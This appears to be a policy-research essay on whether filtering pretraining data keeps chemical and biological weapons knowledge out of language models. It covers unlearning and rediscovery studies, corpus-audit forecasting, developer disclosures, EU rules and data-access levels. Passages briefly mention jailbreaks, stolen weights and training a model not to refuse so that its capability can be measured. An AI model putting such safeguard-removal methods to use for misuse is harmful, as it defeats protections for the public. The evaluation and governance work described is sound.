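*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) disputes a version of this argument, which holds that a capable model with enough data, mathematics and computing power should in principle be able to reconstruct the hypotheses that scientists have discovered. The paper argues that some discoveries need more than finding patterns and working out their consequences. For example, to explain the radiation given off by hot objects, Max Planck had to propose something that classical physics did not contain.

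This objection offers little reassurance about dual-use knowledge, because applying established science seldom takes a leap like Planck's. The need for experiments is a more serious obstacle. The people who first developed a laboratory procedure did so by trying things, measuring the results and trying again, and a model can't get those measurements through reasoning alone.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) draws on Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary facts, which have to be observed, such as the year a novel came out, and systematic facts, which follow from rules, such as which of two numbers is larger. Much of science lies in between, where existing knowledge makes an answer plausible without settling it.

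If a model's guesses on such open questions are right with average probability $\gamma$, then

$$\frac{\text{expected correct guesses}}{\text{expected wrong guesses}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, the model makes one error for every discovery. Suppose a procedure has ten missing details and the model has an even chance of guessing each one. It will get all ten right about 0.1% of the time. But if someone can check each detail separately, finding all ten should take about 20 guesses in total. Rederivation is therefore a greater concern where checking is quick and easy. A computer can run a program in seconds, while a biology experiment may take days and require a skilled experimenter.

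Uzunoglu and colleagues also tested how a model's ability to make discoveries depends on its training data. They trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects, then checked the proposals against results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared exactly once.

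The explanation comes from statistics. If many facts in a sample appear only once, there are probably many others that the sample missed, and a well-calibrated model leaves some probability for them. Let $\hat\mu$ be the number of facts that appear once, divided by the number of training documents. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the data grows, the expected probability that the model gives to true new statements is at most

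$$\beta\,(\hat\mu + \text{calibration error})$$

where $\beta$ is the highest probability that the training data gives to any open candidate.

These models had trained on examples from the field in which they made their discoveries. Facts seen once in training in one science could help a model in another, but only when the training data also included examples from that other science. This suggests that filtering out a subject would also make a model worse at guessing the rest of it, though Uzunoglu and colleagues did not test a filter.

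### Evidence from rediscovery

The most striking examples of models producing new results come from mathematics. Uzunoglu and colleagues report that in 2026 frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, and to a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They mention both in a footnote, without discussing independent verification, and their source for the Navier–Stokes result is OpenAI itself. Even if both results are correct, mathematics is the field where models can most easily derive new knowledge, because a proof needs no measurements.

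A more direct test is to remove a piece of knowledge from a model and see whether the model can work it out again. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, did this with 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. Retraining the models without the algorithms would have cost too much, so they used unlearning, rewarding each model for readable answers that revealed nothing about the target algorithm. They continued until, on average, at least 90% of its answers to test questions revealed nothing.

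Next, they gave the model a programming problem whose time limit required an algorithm about as efficient as the missing one. The model could run code and got feedback after each failure. It made 128 attempts per algorithm without a hint, with a general hint and with a step-by-step explanation. The table shows the average success rate and, in brackets, the number of algorithms the model recovered at least once.

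| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% (6 of 20) | 13.3% (9) | 46.6% (16) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% (10) | 38.8% (13) | 72.5% (20) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% (11) | 40.5% (14) | 73.2% (20) |

There were nine algorithms that no model ever recovered without hints, including the six rated hardest on a programming site. The results with step-by-step hints suggest that the models could still program well enough and mainly lacked the idea. Of the two same-sized Qwen models, the one that reasons before answering did much better. This is consistent with reasoning partly replacing missing knowledge, but that model may also have been the better programmer to begin with.

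Unlearning usually leaves some knowledge behind, so Zhao and colleagues treat these success rates as an approximate upper limit on what the models could reinvent. That limit applies to models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the largest current models would probably reinvent more. Programming also suits reinvention unusually well, because the model can test each idea immediately.

The talkie project avoids the problem of incomplete unlearning, since no one in 1930 had written a computer program in a modern language. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few Python functions and asked them to write others, with 100 attempts per problem. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, a model turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger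 models do better, but the improvement is slow. The test probably underestimates what a filtered model could derive, because these models lack all of computer science, while a filtered model keeps most of the science related to what was removed.

A model's apparent insight can also be memory. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a 20-billion-parameter model could tell which of two theories reinterpreted existing evidence, as Einstein's relativity did. The model was right 87% of the time when the names were left in, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when they were disguised. Even then, it recognised relativity every time because the formula identified it.

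Recall may not be the whole explanation, though. The researchers made up two of the five cases, and accuracy on those fell from 83% to 25%. A model can't recall an invented episode, so the names must have helped in some other way, perhaps by hinting at what the theories meant.

### The origin of the knowledge and the risk

The pretraining corpus can be the source of a model's hazardous knowledge even if a model trained without that material can still look it up or derive it. The evidence about the source is how much filtering the corpus lowers accuracy when the model answers unaided. The risk from a model with a search tool depends more on how much filtering lowers accuracy when the model also has a passage that contains the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found a clear drop when models answered unaided, but their filtered models did well when given such a passage, so filtering may give little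 protection against someone with a search engine.

If a model pieces a hazardous fact together from harmless documents, the corpus is still the source, but the harmless documents matter as well as the hazardous ones. The strongest evidence against the claim that hazardous knowledge originates in the corpus would be a model trained without the relevant text that could derive the facts by reasoning roughly as well as another model recalls them.

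Researchers could tell these cases apart by asking a filtered and an unfiltered model the same questions, with and without time to reason, and with and without search. If the filtered model caught up through reasoning alone, it could derive the answers or infer them from traces left in its corpus. If it caught up only with search, the unfiltered model's advantage came from having read the text, and the risk would remain whenever a user had access to a search tool.

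### A dispute over whether to filter

In early 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained why the company had decided that filtering was not the right protection against chemical and biological weapons. He granted that jailbreaks and stolen model weights matter much less if a model doesn't know the subject.

But Wei said that removing only text directly about such weapons had a relatively small effect on what models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results, and making it work would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became far less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic prefers classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs, partly because it can update them quickly.

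His account of narrow filtering is consistent with Anthropic's published experiment, which lowered WMDP accuracy by about three points. It is also compatible with the claim about the corpus, because if a developer has to remove a lot of biology and chemistry to make a model unhelpful, the most obvious reason is that the useful knowledge is spread across a lot of text.

Kyle O'Brien, lead author on *Deep Ignorance*, replied that outsiders couldn't judge any of this without details. Wei had not said how sophisticated the filters were, whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical tasks, or whether Anthropic had run the experiments in full or extrapolated from simpler ones. O'Brien also asked what had replaced the removed text. In his own project, replacing it with general biology text had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

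He pointed out that his filtered models had scored near chance on WMDP without getting notably worse at ordinary biology, though this was true of their scores on the cloze test and not on the robust multiple-choice questions. Neither test resembles the practical help that worried Wei, so both men could be right about their own experiments.

O'Brien proposed making two models so that filtering would do less harm to science. Most people would use the filtered model, while registered biologists would get a copy trained further on the removed text. Removable modules would serve the same purpose without the extra training.

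One claim in the wider discussion was that Anthropic had filtered Claude Opus 4 to keep it below the company's threshold for stronger protections, and that this had not clearly worked. Public documents partly support this. O'Brien and colleagues list the model's system card among the developer documents that mention filtering pretraining data for harmful content but give no precise details. They also quote Anthropic's explanation that it turned on the stronger protections because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or make such weapons.

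These documents don't establish that the filter was meant to keep Opus 4 below the threshold. They also don't show that it failed, because being unable to rule out that the model reached the threshold is different from finding that it did, and there is no public comparison with an unfiltered Opus 4.

Wallace and colleagues report that, for gpt-oss, OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology than o4-mini, which has similar general ability and whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After they trained o4-mini not to refuse, the two models scored about the same.

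This is weaker evidence against filtering than it may seem. If the relation that Kandpal and colleagues found for trivia applied here, halving the relevant documents would lower accuracy by only about three points, which would be hard to detect between two models that also differ in other ways. Wallace and colleagues say the models' training data differed in how much biology it contained, so the comparison may not test the weapons filter at all.

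Wei and O'Brien disagree partly because they have different kinds of model in mind. Anthropic hosts its models and can monitor how people use them. If its classifiers can stop people from misusing what a model finds online, they should also stop people from misusing what it learned in pretraining, which leaves filtering as a backup for when the classifiers fail or someone steals the weights. Developers can't enforce monitoring on a model that anyone can download, and O'Brien argues that filtering is much more valuable for such models. But developers also can't stop an attacker from connecting a downloaded model to a search engine. The case for filtering open-weight models therefore relies heavily on the untested claim that such an attacker would gain little from the model.

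## Could hazardous capability be forecast from the corpus instead of tested at checkpoints?

If a model gets most of its hazardous knowledge from its corpus, a developer might be able to estimate that knowledge before training by counting the relevant text. The usual method, checkpoint evaluation, tests saved copies of the model during or after training.

*Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) gives some support for looking at the data first. It summarizes one chapter of the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). According to the chapter, biological data are the leading indicator of new AI capabilities, and good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Where datasets are that scarce, outsiders can notice a new one.

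For a language model, a forecast would take four steps. The developer finds the relevant text, counts how many documents state each fact, uses the counts and the model's size to estimate what the model will know, and then estimates what someone could do with that knowledge. For a test with $Q$ questions, the first three steps give

$$\text{expected accuracy} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} g(n_q, M)$$

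where $n_q$ is the number of documents that state the answer to question $q$, $M$ is the number of parameters, and $g$ is the relation between exposure, model size and accuracy.

### How large the errors are

The keyword search that O'Brien and colleagues used flagged about 69% of the harmless documents in the harder of two test sets, judging by its reported precision and recall. It flagged only 8.4% of all documents in the pretraining corpus. The rates differ because the harmless test documents were mostly biology papers and web pages that the keywords had already caught. A false-alarm rate measured on one set of documents can therefore be badly wrong for another.

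The count of flagged documents also depends on the method. On the same pretraining corpus, the keywords alone flagged about nine times as many documents as the keywords followed by a classifier with a 50% threshold. Nobody knows the true number, so a developer couldn't tell which count was closer.

Counting documents per fact adds another error. Only about a third of the documents that Kandpal and colleagues counted as relevant could answer the question, so a simple count would be about three times too high. It could also be too low, because it misses documents that state the fact under a different name. Ranking facts by frequency is more reliable, because facts rare in one web corpus tend to be rare in others. An outsider could use a public corpus to guess which facts are common in a private one, as long as the developer hasn't filtered the private corpus.

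The third step reduces the effect of these errors because accuracy rises slowly with exposure. Based on the relation from Kandpal and colleagues' data, a threefold error in the count changes the forecast by about 5 points, and a ninefold error by about 10. But 10 points is nearly as much as the 11 points above chance that O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored on the cloze test. The relation is also an average over many facts. For a single fact near the threshold at which a model starts to learn it, a threefold error could lead to a forecast that the model won't know something it will recall easily.

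Forecasts for larger models also require extrapolation. Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent which implies that a model 100 times larger can learn facts roughly 370 times rarer, but the exponent they measured implies roughly 200 times rarer. Post-training then changes how much of its knowledge the model shows. Reinforcement learning raised one model's accuracy by 16 points, which is more than the effect of a ninefold error in the count.

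The filtering experiments don't establish how knowledge relates to capability, which is the last step in the forecast. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP measures factual knowledge, while real capability may also require skills such as interpreting images and using tools. Nobody can quantify the error in this step until someone compares models' scores on factual tests with their success at harmless practical tasks.

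Forecasting is easier for protein models, because a database lookup gives a nearly exact count of viral sequences. A developer could also extend the trend Maiwald and colleagues measured to a somewhat larger model. But most of the performance lost to filtering was on a single family of viruses, so the total number of viral sequences would have poorly predicted the model's capability on other families.

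### A worked example with rare documents

Errors in the first step get much worse when the target text is rare. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a corpus has 500 million documents, of which 50,000 are hazardous, and a classifier finds 95% of the hazardous ones but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. With $N$ documents, $H$ of them hazardous, a detection rate $s$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the number it flags is

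$$F = sH + f(N-H) = 47{,}500 + 4{,}999{,}500 \approx 5.05 \text{ million}$$

Under 1% of the flagged documents are hazardous, and the classifier misses 2,500 that are. The total therefore says almost nothing about how much hazardous text there is:

| Corpus | Documents flagged | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 hazardous documents | 5,047,000 | – |
| No hazardous documents | 5,000,000 | −0.9% |
| 100,000 hazardous documents | 5,094,000 | +0.9% |
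| 50,000 hazardous documents, false-alarm rate of 1.1% | 5,546,950 | +9.9% |

A developer using this count as a warning sign would barely notice if the hazardous text doubled. The count would rise ten times as much as it would from that doubling if the false-alarm rate went up by a tenth of a percentage point, which could happen because the new corpus contained more ordinary biology.

In principle, the developer can subtract the false alarms:

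$$H = \frac{F - fN}{s - f}$$

This requires knowing $f$ very precisely. Assuming a rate of 0.99% gives an estimate of about 103,000 hazardous documents, while assuming 1.01% gives a negative number. To estimate $H$ to within about 10%, the developer would need to know $f$ to within a thousandth of a percentage point, which would take a sample of roughly 100 million labelled harmless documents.

Checking the flagged documents by hand takes far less work. In a random sample of 10,000, experts should find about 94 hazardous ones, give or take 10, which is enough to estimate the total number of correctly flagged documents to within about 10%. A second classifier could reduce the number of documents experts need to read. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, nearly half of the documents flagged by both would be hazardous. Real classifiers tend to make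 similar mistakes because they respond to the same vocabulary, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

Neither method finds the 2,500 missed documents. They make up about one in 198,000 of the unflagged documents, which is too rare to find by random sampling. Their effect depends on how many facts they are spread across. At the average document length in the corpus of O'Brien and colleagues, the example corpus would contain about 610 billion tokens. By the rough threshold from Chang and colleagues' work, a model would then need to see a fact about seven times, evenly spaced, to retain it. In the worst case, the missed documents could keep about 350 facts above that threshold, even if each document contained only one. They would matter much less if they were spread over many thousands of facts.

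Counts of proxy text are more useful because there is more of it. If 1% of the documents in the example were relevant, about half of the flagged documents would be relevant, and doubling the relevant text would raise the count by 48%. A developer who wants an early warning would therefore do better to count text on the broader subject than to look for the few hazardous documents. The broader count is less specific, since harmless research alone could raise it.

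### Text about a subject and text that teaches it

The text a classifier finds on a subject may not be the text that teaches a model about it. A news report on an outbreak may name the virus repeatedly but teach a model nothing a laboratory could use. A model may learn a good deal from a general methods textbook that uses none of the terms a filter looks for.

The filtering experiments show this gap between relevance and influence. Models learned less from the documents that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier scored highest than from the same amount of text from the WMDP team's papers, and a filter worked less well with Anthropic's most accurate classifier.

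A better count would weight each document by how much it improves the model's answers. Influence functions estimate such weights, but they require a trained model, so a developer can't use them before its first training run. A developer could compute the weights on an earlier or smaller model and use them to choose examples for the classifier. Retraining the smaller model without the highest-weighted documents would then show whether the weights were right, at least for that model.

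### Data audits and checkpoint evaluations

| | Data audit | Checkpoint evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the model trains on the data | After the model has trained on the data |
| Main cost | Scanning the corpus and paying experts to check samples | Running the tests, from short quizzes to long studies with people |
| Elicitation | Needs none, but can't show what the model will reveal | Gives too low a result if testers don't bring out everything the model knows |
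| Skills from later training | Misses most of them | Covers them if the tests require those skills |
| Search and other tools | Gives no information | Can include them |

The main advantage of a corpus audit is that it can be done before training. If a test finds dangerous knowledge late in a long run, the developer may have to repeat the run. Tests on early checkpoints and small trial models give some warning, but they can miss a subject that models learn abruptly.

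An audit takes much less computation than training, though it may take a larger share of hardware time. Building and running the filter of O'Brien and colleagues took less than 1% as much computation as training a model. But the filtering run occupied 80 Nvidia H100 processors for about a day and a half, or some 2,900 processor-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. Idle time may explain part of the difference between these two comparisons, since the keyword search doesn't need such processors. A developer who trains several models on the same corpus has to scan it only once.

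Running a multiple-choice test on a saved model costs relatively little. The evaluations that come closest to measuring capability, such as trials that compare people working with and without the model, are expensive. A corpus audit can't replace them because it examines only the training text.

Later training is a problem for audits even when the auditor sees all of the data. A test of molecular design would have shown that ether0 could outperform human experts at the task, but an auditor could not have learned this just by counting the chemistry problems ether0 was trained on.

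Tools limit corpus audits in a similar way. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body, warns that developers' efforts to keep knowledge out of a model fail if someone adds that knowledge during use or by fine-tuning. A low count of hazardous material in the corpus has the same weakness, because it doesn't cover what the model could later get from a document or a search engine. But an evaluator can give the model a browser and test it again, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

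### Using counts to decide what to test

A developer could use an audit to decide which tests to run and when, and then rely on the tests for the actual measurement. Such a scheme might work as follows:

1. Before pretraining, scan the whole corpus and have experts check a random sample of the flagged documents. For each question in a proxy test, estimate how many documents state the answer, and forecast the score.
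2. During pretraining, test subjects with high counts earliest and most often. Schedule the tests by how much relevant text the model has read, as well as by time or compute.
3. Test just before and just after midtraining, which may contain far more relevant text than its size suggests.
4. Scan the post-training data too, including answers written by other models. Repeat the full tests, with tools, when new data contain relevant text or train a relevant skill.

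Developers would test a model earlier if they counted many hazardous passages in its corpus, but they should always run the final tests, even when the count is low, because the model might still infer or look up what the corpus lacks.

A large gap between the forecast and the result would also suggest what to check next. If a model scored far above its forecast, the scan might have missed some text, or the model might be inferring facts from related material. Searching the corpus for the specific answers the model got right could help show which. If it scored far below, the model might have learned little from the flagged text, or the testers might not have brought out what it knew. Sampling many answers per question could help distinguish these.

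Researchers could test such forecasts without training new models, because O'Brien and colleagues have released their training data and models trained with several levels of filtering. For each WMDP question, researchers could count the documents that contain the answer, predict which models should get it right, and compare the predictions with the models' actual answers. If the predictions were no better than guessing, there would be little reason to use document counts for larger models.

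### What developers disclose

Outsiders have very little information for forecasting a commercial model's hazardous capability from its corpus. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues listed documents from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic that mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content, but none gave precise details or amounts. OpenAI said it had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but it didn't give their original sizes, so outsiders can't estimate how much biology remained.

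A useful disclosure could fit on half a page. For their own models, O'Brien and colleagues report the number of documents, the share flagged at each stage, the filter's error rates on labelled documents, and the scores with and without filtering. With these figures, an outsider could check most of the arithmetic in a forecast. If the disclosure also included results from a hand-checked sample, they could correct for false alarms.

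### The EU's summary of training content

The European Union requires companies to publish a summary of the content they used to train any general-purpose model they sell or release there, including open-source ones. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The summary covers every stage of training, from pretraining to post-training, but in little detail.

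Companies only have to report the amount of training text as one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The models of O'Brien and colleagues and Olmo 3 would both be in the middle range, although Olmo 3 trained on more than ten times as much text. Removing 8% of a corpus would rarely move a model from one range to another. Companies don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources.

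Companies must name large public datasets, those that make up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type used for training. They must also list the web domains that supplied the most text, up to the top 10% of the domains they scraped, though smaller companies can list fewer. An outsider could therefore check whether a major scientific archive was among the main sources, but smaller specialist sources could easily go unnamed. The academic papers that O'Brien and colleagues used in midtraining came to about 11 billion tokens, or 2% of all their training text. Because that is below the 3% threshold, a company with the same data could describe the collection only in general terms, even though it was probably one of the richest sources of proxy knowledge.

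The template also requires a general description of how the company removed illegal content. Virology papers are legal, so a company probably wouldn't have to mention a filter that removed them. The section on synthetic data may be more useful, because a company that trained its model on another model's outputs must name that model if it is on the market, and otherwise describe it. An outsider could then see whether a model with a filtered corpus had been trained on the outputs of a model with an unfiltered one.

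For models released before 2 August 2025, companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary. The European Commission set 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The AI Office, which supervises compliance with the rules, can check whether a company has filled in the template properly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the training data.

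### The EU's code of practice

Companies with the most advanced models can also sign a voluntary code. Under its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories commit to light tests at "trigger points", which they can define by time, training compute, stage of development or other measures. They must also carry out a full risk assessment before release.

Data counts could fit into this process without any change to the code. The code lists reviews of training data as one way to gather information about a risk, and signatories must use the information they gather when they design their tests. However, its example of such a review is checking for poisoning or tampering, not measuring how much a corpus contains on a dangerous subject. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk. A count could support that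 estimate but couldn't replace a test, because signatories must define these levels mainly by what a model can do.

According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, the code also lists training-data filtering as an example of a safety measure, and signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model before release. The AI Office might therefore learn about a filter that the public never hears of. Independent evaluators get access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and can test what it knows. But the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* has no matching provision for access to the corpus, so they can't check a company's forecast against its data.

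### Biosecurity data levels

A proposal from 2026 would control some data before any developer could train on them. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sort biological data into five levels, according to how much they expect each kind to contribute to dangerous capabilities:

| Level | Kind of data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is most biological data | Open |
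| 1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | For people with verified identities |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect humans | With approval for each use |
| 4 | Data on variants with enhanced traits, for virus families that could cause human pandemics | After advance screening |

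At the top two levels, researchers would run their code on the data inside secure computing environments and take out only results that had passed a check. An independent board of experts would set the classification rules, which would apply to both private and publicly funded research. Scientists could appeal decisions.

This rule is based on a forecast from data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that data mainly enable capabilities close to the information in them, and say the levels would need revision if models could generalise well enough from less sensitive data. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, which suggests this concern is realistic.

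The proposal covers newly created data because nobody can recall data from the open web (Axios, *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026), so it would do little about the papers and web pages already in language models' corpora. Access logs would let the board check which developers had obtained controlled data, and watermarks could help trace a leak. This would be a much better record for biology-specific models than anything the EU requires, but it would show little about what general-purpose models learned from ordinary text. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discuss the distinction between these two kinds of model on the podcast *Scaling Laws*.

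Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) report in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the general idea of controlling such data. One concern is that controls could slow the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked early in that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That addresses the concern for most of a pandemic, but not for the first days or weeks, when officials may not yet have recognised the outbreak.

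### Secrecy, copyright and censorship

Companies have commercial reasons to keep their data secret, since the choice and mix of text affect how good a model is. The European Commission accepted this when it decided not to require companies to disclose the exact mix. Companies also have a security reason, because a list of the most hazardous documents in a corpus would help an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text they had filtered out, even though it was only proxy material. But they published their methods, totals and error rates, so it is possible to disclose the quantities without the documents. A company that considered even the totals too sensitive could show them to a regulator or an auditor in confidence.

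Copyright is another reason for companies to avoid keeping detailed records. A main purpose of the EU summary is to help copyright holders enforce their rights, and a document-by-document audit could become evidence in a lawsuit. A safety audit only has to publish totals by subject, which don't identify anyone's work. But the company would still have the underlying records, and a court might order it to hand them over. An auditor could reduce this risk by keeping only the counts and the small sample that experts had checked.

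The censorship objection is more fundamental. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that governments and companies can control information with the same methods developers use to make models safe. A filter that removes virology can just as easily remove accounts of a massacre. They cite reports that Chinese companies filter training data with lists of politically sensitive keywords. They also cite evidence that Western models give censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, because so much of the available text has already passed through state censorship. Filtering changes a model more deeply than training it to refuse, since no prompt can bring out a fact the model never learned.

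Ball and Hackemann don't want safety research to stop. They note that filtering a pretraining corpus takes a great deal of computing power and access to the whole training process, so only a few companies, and the states that can direct them, can do it. Among other remedies, they call for better auditing and for competition between models. An audit that only counts text removes nothing from the corpus, although the same classifier could later be used as a filter. If a company published which subjects it filters and how much it removes from each, it would be easier to tell a biosecurity filter from a political one. A censor could lie, so the figures would protect the public only if someone independent could check them against the corpus.
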